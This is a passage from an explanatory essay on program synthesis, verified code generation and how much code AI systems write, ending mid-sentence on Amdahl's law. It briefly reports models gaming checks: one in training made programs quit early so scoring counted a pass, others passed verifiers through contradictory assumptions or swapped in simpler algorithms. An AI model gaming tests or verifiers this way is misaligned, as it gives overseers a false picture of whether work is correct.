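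*Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013), by Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken, describes STOKE, a system that improves a program by making random changes to it rather than trying every possible program. STOKE keeps changes that make the program faster or more correct, and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse. Placement programs that use simulated annealing also accept some worse layouts, which helps them escape mediocre ones. For a routine that multiplies large numbers in encryption software, STOKE found a version with 11 instructions. That was 16 fewer than the widely used compiler gcc produced at a high optimisation setting, and STOKE's version ran 1.6 times as fast. A solver then checked that it was equivalent to the original.

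Genetic programming, a form of the evolutionary programming that Lanier tried, writes programs from scratch and swaps parts between the best ones. In *Genetic Programming* (1992), John Koza evolved a controller for a simulated ant that had to find 89 pieces of food along a trail with gaps. One successful controller had 18 operations, such as "if there is food ahead, move, otherwise turn left".

Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning for the same kind of search. Their system, AlphaDev, described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and was rewarded for correctness and speed. Its routine for three items had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human version. For four items it matched the human version's 28, and for five it used 42 instead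 of 46. Its longest sorting routine, for lists of up to five items, had 63 instructions instead of 115.

These routines went into the standard C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. They made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The improvement is valuable because programs sort so often, but AlphaDev found a better way to write a known subroutine, not a new way to sort long lists. Cassio Neri soon published another three-item routine in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023).

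### Why the programs stayed small

In all these searches, the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. If a processor has 1,000 possible instructions, counting each choice of registers separately, there are 10^12 programs of four instructions. A computer checking a billion per second could check them all in about 17 minutes, but programs of six instructions would take it 32 years. Solvers, random changes and learned guesses raise the limit to a few dozen instructions, but a large application has millions.

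The other limit is writing the specification, which faster search doesn't make easier. Sorting is unusually easy to specify, and for five items there are only 541 possible orderings to test, counting ties. A payroll program, by contrast, has to apply tax law, so a complete formal specification would have to include every rate, threshold and exemption. It could be about as long as the program itself and as easy to get wrong.

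Tests are much easier to write than a full specification, but a program found by search can pass them and still be wrong in ways they don't check. GenProg, a genetic programming system, repairs bugs by copying, deleting and moving statements in a program until it passes its tests. Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported in 2012 that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs for about $8 each. Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches in 2015 and judged that GenProg had correctly fixed only two of the bugs. Most of the patches amounted to deleting the functionality that misbehaved, and many failed the tests once the researchers fixed the faulty scripts that ran them.

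### Code that comes with a proof

Language models largely avoid the exponential growth because they propose code that resembles what people write instead of working through all the possibilities. They also make mistakes, so researchers began asking them for a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. An ordinary program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model to get it right.

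Most of this work uses one of three systems. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that passes most of the reasoning to a solver. Verus does the same for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The author's main job in both is to supply hints, especially *loop invariants*, which are statements that are true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the author has to build the proof from explicit steps, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

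In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in the three languages. The model had to write the code and the proof for each specification. For most tasks it had five attempts, and it saw the error messages after each failure. The researchers blocked known tricks, such as telling the verifier to assume a false statement, from which anything can be proved. Adding a description in English made no significant difference.

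Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspected that easy tasks had inflated such scores. For *AlgoVeri*, they chose 77 textbook algorithms, such as inserting an item into a balanced tree or finding the shortest path in a network, and specified each one the same way in all three languages. These algorithms are harder to verify because each step changes only a small part of the structure, but the proof has to track a property of the whole structure.

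| Tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

Dafny's solver handles much of the proof that an author has to write in Lean, which probably explains most of the difference between the two. Verus also has a solver, but its code has to handle details such as numbers too large for the memory allotted to them.

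These rates are already out of date. *VeriContest* (May 2026) contains about a thousand competition problems in Rust, each with an expert-checked specification. GPT-5.5 scored highest of ten models. It wrote correct code from the description for 92% of the problems and an adequate specification for 48%. Given both the code and the specification, it produced an acceptable Verus proof on its first attempt for only 14%. It completed the whole task, from description to verified code, for 5%.

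By October, proof was no longer the bottleneck on these problems. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the code and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number, returning 0 if the result is too large. The program moves digits one at a time from the end of one number to the end of another, so 123 and 0 become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The agent found the invariant that makes the proof work, which is that continuing from any of these intermediate states gives the same final answer. It took about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean for a program of about a dozen lines.

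The jump from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress between May and October because GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem, while the agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and experiment in between. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier. But they also ran the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, though it might have seen the published proofs in training. Even so, much cheaper models did nearly as well in Lean, where no proofs of these theorems existed to copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest effort setting proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest.

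Larger programs are harder. For *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues built 43 Lean projects from real software, with 2,705 specifications, and gave agents 90 minutes to write the code and the proofs. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, satisfied 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The remaining specifications usually depended on the same few missing invariants, so more attempts at each separately would not have helped. The study tested models older than Opus 5.5, and a current agent might well complete more. With a person to guide it, an agent can already write a substantial proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote the correctness proof for part of a compiler. The researchers gave it high-level advice and reviewed its work but wrote none of the proof directly.

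### Weak and wrong specifications

A proof guarantees only what the specification states, which can be almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system that has a model write Dafny code and then translates it into Python. On a standard set of small Python problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no claim about their output, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% referred to a property that the specification defined. That figure comes from a check on the form of the text, which would also reject a good specification written in a different style. The paper's own system passes this check by design, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

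A specification can also define the output correctly but leave out how the program should produce it. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini-3 Flash passed Dafny's verifier on 56% of tasks, but only 40% when they also checked that it had written the requested algorithm. Some programs had passed the verifier by using contradictory assumptions, and others used a simpler, slower method that met the same specification. Ye and colleagues also saw agents replace a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. That may be worthwhile in some software, but the agent can't tell from the specification whether it is.

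Human oversight of specifications is also fallible. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that the specification was too weak in about 9% of them and had been badly translated from another language by a model in another 15%. The risk is greater when the model writes the specification for its own code, because it can then prove whatever it chose to state. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the specification fixed for this reason.

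Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing Brooks's argument in *SWE-Proof*. They produced a formal specification for each of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Verifying a whole project would be impractical, so they modelled only the code that had to change and wrote down assumptions about the functions it calls. They then gave the reports to Claude Opus 4.8.

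Without any specification, the model's changes passed the hidden tests for 85% of the reports. An audit then looked for inputs on which those changes behaved differently from the project's accepted fix, and only 58% passed. Some of these differences may not be mistakes, but the tests had clearly missed a lot. When the model received a correct formal specification, it passed the tests on about 95% of the reports, and nearly all of those solutions also passed verification. Some of this gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, since that information alone raised the model's score to 88%.

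When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Those that failed usually described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. The auditors were language models, so this figure is an estimate, but other studies had similar results. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested models on 400 problems in four programming languages and also found that poor specifications limited their performance. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system that turns English into verified C code. It succeeded on 80% of the tasks whose descriptions already named the functions and the cases to handle, compared with 45% and 59% on two other sets.

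This looks like the pattern Brooks predicted, with machines taking over the proofs, which are accidental by his definition, and struggling to say what the program should do. But language models also wrote Ma and colleagues' 500 correct specifications, with checks by solvers and other models, after seeing the accepted fix and its tests. The models could express the requirements formally once they had the answer, but when they had only the bug report and the existing code, they often failed to work out everything the project's developers wanted.

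## How much code AI systems write

Most people who ask a language model for a program type something like "add a button that exports this table", run the result, and ask for changes if it is wrong. They don't supply a formal specification or a proof. AI systems now write a large part of new software this way, but estimates of the share range from about 5% to nearly all, depending on whose code is measured and what is counted.

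### How a language model writes code

A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given `def area(width, height): return`, the model assigns a high probability to `width`, then to `*`, then to `height`, because many similar functions in its training text continue that way. Programmers often write a comment in plain English just above the code that carries it out, so a model that learns to predict the code also learns to connect requests with programs.

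In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether language models could write correct programs for 164 short problems. GPT-3, a general language model, solved none of them. Codex, which had further training on public code from GitHub, solved 28.8% on its first attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2%, but it could not reliably identify which attempts were correct.

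Developers now use tests to close that gap during training, through a form of reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt a task several times, run the tests, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. One common method counts a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts the group's average from each result. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so developers need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

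Tests are easy to run millions of times, but training a model on them rewards passing the tests, which isn't always the same as doing the job. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training had learned to make programs quit early in a way that the scoring software counted as a pass.

A coding agent also runs tests while it works. Suppose a user reports that dates in an exported file are sometimes a day early. The agent searches the project and finds that the export code converts the time zone before dropping the time of day. It writes a test using a time just after midnight, and the test fails as the user described. It removes the conversion and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but an older one now fails because a billing page uses the same function. The agent restores the function, gives the export its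 own version without the conversion, and stops when every test passes.

Tests and error messages let an AI agent notice many of its mistakes and go back to fix them. Without this feedback, long tasks would usually fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

The loop resembles Sketch's, but Sketch checked its programs against a formal specification. The agent has only a sentence from a user and any tests that exist. It often writes some of those tests itself, so if it misunderstood the request, they may be wrong in the same way as the code. Language models can attempt far more kinds of software than program synthesis could, but nothing guarantees that the result is correct.

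### Three shares from one month

Programmers save their work in *commits*, each a set of changes with a short description. A *pull request* is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project, and *merging* it adds them. A company can count AI's contribution at any of these stages.

In an invented example, a team's AI tools generate 12,000 lines of code in a month, and its people type 4,000. The team throws away 5,000 of the AI's lines, merges 3,000 after editing them, and merges the other 4,000 unchanged. It also throws away 1,000 of the hand-typed lines and merges 3,000, for a total of 10,000 merged lines. Of the 200 commits containing these lines, only 30 have a note that AI helped, because most of the team uses tools that don't add one.

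| What the team counts | AI | Total | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines generated | 12,000 | 16,000 | 75% |
| Lines merged unedited | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Commits marked as AI-assisted | 30 | 200 | 15% |

All three shares are correct. The team could also credit AI with the lines that people edited, which would bring AI's share to 70% of merged lines. None of the shares measures how much of the work AI did. An engineer who spends two days finding a faulty line and then changes it adds one line to the count.

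### What the companies report

Most company figures come from brief remarks by executives. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives Google's figures over time. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, collected claims from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* quotes Microsoft's chief executive. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* gives the company's figures for early 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's most recent figure comes from its IPO filing, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

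| Speaker | Period | AI-written share | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code that AI generates and engineers review |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | The same |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | The same |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | April 2025 | "maybe 20%, 30%" | Code in its repositories and some projects |
| A researcher at OpenAI | January 2026 | 100% | His own code |
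| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Boris Cherny, Anthropic | January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" | Code across the company |
| Anthropic spokesperson | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | Contributions to its code |

Google's wording leaves unclear whether a line that AI drafts and an engineer then edits counts as AI-written. In the invented month, 40% and 70% would fit that wording equally well. In June 2024, four months before the company published its first figure of 25%, *AI in software engineering at Google*, a post by Google's own researchers, attributed half of all code characters to AI suggestions. The researchers divided the number of characters engineers accepted from AI by the total number they accepted or typed, which excluded pasted text.

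By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considered the percentage of code written by AI meaningful, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. He said AI now influences nearly every line that Google ships. He has a point, since a share that has reached 75% can grow by at most a third, however much the tools improve.

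Nadella's estimate is vaguer than the headlines about it. He said this code was probably "all written by software", a phrase that could also cover older programs that generate routine code without AI. For OpenAI, Nolan quotes a researcher who posts under the name Roon, but one programmer's habits are weak evidence of how a whole company works.

In January, Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said it wrote all his code and nearly all of his colleagues'. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a range 10 to 30 percentage points lower that month, but put the AI-written share of Claude Code's own code at about 90%. Programmers who build a coding agent probably use it more than their colleagues do, so Cherny seems more likely to have been generalising from an unusual team than disagreeing about the facts.

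The share filing is more careful than a social media post, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define its main term, "contribution," or say how much of the code reaches customers without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges that no outsider has verified several of its operating figures, and it has a commercial interest in the code figure because it sells Claude.

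The filing also says that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in July to September 2026 as in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a share of 90%. The tenth that Claude did not write would be 4.5 times the average engineer's entire output in 2024, when people still typed nearly all of it. Engineers who now mostly direct and review an agent can't be typing several times as much as before. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for hand-written code per engineer just to have stayed level. So either "more than 90%" is a large understatement, or the remainder includes text that nobody typed, such as files generated by other programs.

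### What outsiders can measure

People outside these companies can ask programmers, guess from the style of the code, or look for labels that AI tools leave behind.

The simplest way to measure how much code AI writes is to ask programmers. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That definition is broad, and few programmers keep count of how much of their code involves AI.

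In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell human-written from AI-written Python functions by their style. (A function is a named block of code that does one task.) Their human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To make the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Both functions in a pair did the same thing, so the classifier had to rely on how the code did it.

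No classifier of this kind is perfect, so they corrected for its mistakes. If *d* is the share of functions it flags, *t* the share of AI-written functions it flags in a test, and *f* the share of human ones it wrongly flags, then

AI-written share = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a detector flags 90% of AI-written functions, 10% of human-written ones, and 34% of all functions in a project, the estimated share of AI-written functions is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

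Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of code in the United States. Their 2025 preprint gave 30.1% for the United States, 24.3% for Germany, 21.6% for India and 11.7% for China. People who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their functions, compared with 28% for the most experienced users. The estimated US share was close to zero in 2020 and rose after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, as one would expect if the classifier were detecting AI-written code.

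The correction works only if *t* and *f* are the same in real projects as in the test. The AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. If newer models write differently and the classifier detects only 70% of their functions, the true share in the example above is 40%, not 30%. The estimate could also be too high. If people pick up habits from the AI code they read and the classifier wrongly flags 15% of the functions people write, the true share is about 25%. The study covers only public Python code, and only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines.

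The data in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* end in 2024. When Nolan reported in January 2026 that 29% of the functions studied "are now AI-written", the figure was a year old, and coding agents had become common since then.

Agents' work is easier to count because many agents label their commits. A commit made with Claude Code, for example, may end with a line naming Claude as co-author. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) searched for such labels in 5,682 GitHub projects that much other software depends on. It counted commits that listed an AI agent as author, named an AI as co-author or assistant, or carried a label specific to a particular tool. These commits rose from 0.48% of the total in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

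These are minimum figures, since programmers can delete the line or use tools that never add one. Nesbitt found 353 projects with instruction files for coding agents, and 125 of them had no marked commit all year. Some of those 125 may never have used their instructions, but it is unlikely that this is true of all of them. The growth is also uncertain. Much of the increase in early 2026 came from Claude Code, whose co-author lines rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March. A programmer who switched to it from a tool that leaves no mark would look like a new user of AI.

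The choice of projects matters even more. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found marks of AI use on fewer than 1% of commits to fifteen large projects in the first half of 2026, while Nesbitt's share for the same months was 4.13%. Nesbitt looked for more kinds of marks, but searching O'Grady's projects for all of them raised the share only to 1.05%. O'Grady deliberately favoured projects in C, an old language common in operating systems, while Nesbitt's sample included many smaller and newer projects run by companies. Even in Nesbitt's sample, ten projects accounted for 40.8% of the marked commits, and most active projects had none.

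Counts of pull requests give much higher shares. In September 2026, agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts a pull request if it can detect that an agent wrote the first draft. The figure doesn't measure the share of lines, and GitHub calls it a minimum because it misses agents that leave no trace.

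The volumes suggest that the detection method misses many agents. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, which implies about 18 million then. Given the two percentages, the total rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million. Pull requests with no detected agent therefore rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. Undetected agents seem a likelier explanation for much of that rise than people becoming busier.

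An independent count is somewhat lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found that 32.5% of pull requests in a sample from public projects, through 27 September, were marked as involving an agent. Amplifying warns that its count of agent-opened pull requests misses agents that run only in a programmer's terminal, because the user opens those pull requests. It prefers pull requests to commits because agents save their work at different rates. Google's agent Jules makes about 3.4 commits per pull request and GitHub Copilot's agent about two, while Replit's saves after every prompt. An agent that saves more often would raise AI's share of commits without writing more code.

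Nesbitt's 5% and GitHub's 40% are compatible because they describe different software. Nesbitt's figure covers established packages that much other code relies on, while GitHub's covers the whole site, where new projects produced about 55% of commits from June onwards, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). GitHub also detected AI involvement in a larger share of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust (40% to 44%) than in Java, C# and C++ (21% to 34%).

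In September 2026, developers merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. In February, the merge rate for agent-started pull requests was 83%, slightly below the rate for others. But the person who runs an agent often also decides whether to merge its work, so acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than it would be if someone else had reviewed the code.

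### How large a job an agent can finish

An agent could write most of a company's code in small pieces without being able to finish a large job alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to measure how large a job they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

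where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes half of the 16-hour tasks, 80% of the four-hour tasks and 94% of the one-hour tasks. The hours are human working time, and the model may take much less.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

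In May 2026 METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview fails half the time was at least 16 hours, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. To find that length, METR needs enough tasks on which the model fails. Long tasks are expensive to make because each one takes days of paid work by skilled people. METR's figures therefore can't show whether the trend has continued since then.

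A 16-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do two days of any programmer's work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most are scored automatically. A programmer at work may spend much of the first day finding out what the customer wants.

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is closer to everyday work. It uses real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The model receives a report or request, along with the code as it stood at the time, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests failed until the project's developers made their fix, and others already passed and should continue to. The best model in the original study solved about 2% of the problems. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers judged clear and fair, and by the end of 2025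 the best models solved about 80% of them.

OpenAI then audited the set and announced in February 2026 that the set no longer measured coding ability well. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the report never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A higher score could therefore mean that a model was better at programming or that it remembered what the tests required.

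The audit by Ma and colleagues showed that tests can also be too lenient. Scores on benchmarks like SWE-bench can therefore be too low or too high, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

Some developers have now given agents much larger jobs. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, described using agents to port its 535,496 lines of code from the Zig language to Rust. The port took 11 days, an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take about 1,070 hours, or a dozen reviewers working full time for all 11 days, so confidence in the result must rest largely on tests.

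Agents are unusually well suited to porting a program to another language, because the old program defines what the new one should do, as it does for a superoptimiser. Bun also had a large set of tests written in JavaScript and TypeScript, which work whatever language Bun itself is written in. Rust's compiler rejects many common memory errors, and many agents can work on different files at once. The complex migration that Google says agents and engineers completed six times faster than a year earlier was the same kind of job. Sumner is an interested party, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Even so, his account shows that agents can rewrite a large and widely used program when they have a working version to copy, though people had spent years deciding what that version should do.

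### Forecasts and results

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Six months later, ITPro judged that the industry was nowhere near 90%. AI was writing about 50% of the code at Google, one of its heaviest users, that autumn. The twelve-month forecast also failed. In March 2026 AI agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub. That count misses a good deal of AI use, but even Google's share was only 75% in April.

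Amodei's prediction was more accurate for his own company. The upper end of Anthropic's range for January 2026 was 90%, and the company reported passing 90% in September, a year after his six-month deadline. He seems to have expected other companies to adopt the tools almost as fast as the people who build them.

In January 2026, Cherny similarly expected most of the industry to report figures like Anthropic's "in the coming months". By September, GitHub as a whole had not reached them. Also in January, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That window runs until January 2027, but in the autumn Anthropic's filing still described engineers directing and reviewing Claude's work.

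Mark Zuckerberg told Nadella in April 2025 that AI might do half of Meta's development within a year. His prediction was vaguer than Amodei's, because "development" includes planning, testing and fixing code as well as writing it, and Zuckerberg did not say how Meta would measure AI's share.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted in the spring of 2025 that AI would write 95% of code within five years. That figure already looks achievable at Google and Anthropic, but reaching it wouldn't require people to write any less code than they do now. A team that writes 1,000 lines a month by hand would reach 95% if its agents added another 19,000, even if those lines weren't needed. Scott expected people to remain responsible for the more important part of the work, deciding what the software should do.

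## Whether more code means more software

AI coding tools can raise output at one stage of software development without raising it at the next. Programmers write code, projects merge some of it, companies release products built from it, and users get some value from those products. Anyone who measures only how much code is written may badly overestimate how much value users get.

A hypothetical team makes a calendar app. Before it had coding agents, it wrote 10,000 lines of code, merged 40 changes and released one new version each month. With agents it writes 50,000 lines a month, partly because the agents use more lines for the same job. It merges only 80 changes, because two senior engineers have to approve each one and can't read any faster. It still releases one version a month, and most customers keep using the same few features, so users have hardly noticed the difference. But a two-line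 fix that stops the app from losing appointments might be worth more to them than everything else the team did that year.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated that, before coding agents became common, AI was already writing 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this increased quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%, according to the summary of their dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). Much of the AI's code presumably replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

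### Trials that time programmers

The most direct way to test whether a tool saves time is to decide at random when people may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment at METR, with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Nate Rush told Fortune that most of them had spent a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to fit the project. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for results.

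Those programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is out of date. But they also misjudged their own speed, which is still a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out an effect of zero.

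METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If she holds back those four, the trial would show no effect. People who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

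METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis posted on a forum, tried to account for the missing tasks and people and estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. So by late 2025 AI was probably saving experienced programmers some time on the tasks in METR's trial, but these data give no evidence that it doubled their speed.

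### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

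AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain, since different methods of estimating a single average effect of adopting AI gave increases from 14% to 42%.

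Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to reach the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. After adjusting for differences between developers, the researchers found 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, with 2.1 times as many for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. Developers might have finally been getting to old bugs, or they might have been repairing new AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which from the company's records.

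Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The result for older projects fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on mature projects. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

He and colleagues see the company as a near-ideal case and its gains as an upper bound for the industry. The gains came with higher spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Even when developers don't pad the count, the number of pull requests doesn't measure how much the added code accomplishes.

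### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at later stages of the process. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, comparing each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. They distinguished three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work under a programmer's supervision; and agents that take a task and return a pull request. The table gives the increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after people adopted each kind.

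| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Adding across each row gives the paper's headline results: about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. (A release is a version packaged for others to use.) These figures slightly exaggerate the drop from commits to releases, because the commits figure includes autonomous agents and the releases figure doesn't. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases. The releases estimate also leaves out programmers who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool, so it misses anyone who released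 a first program with AI's help.

People might take up a new tool as they start a busy period, which would make any tool seem to increase output. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its new users made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of the gain credited to AI may therefore come from busy periods, but probably not most of the 109% gain for supervised agents.

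Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not increased, and a growing share of them had almost no users.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or users haven't discovered them yet. Total use may not rise even if the new apps are valuable, because people have limited time for apps and a better one may replace another. The measure also excludes software that companies build for their own use and improvements to existing apps. The result is good evidence against a boom in popular new apps, but weaker evidence that AI has created little value.

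### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind Brooks's argument, in which a tool eliminates part of a job, is a special case of Amdahl's law. The law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, also covers a part that only becomes faster. If that part takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

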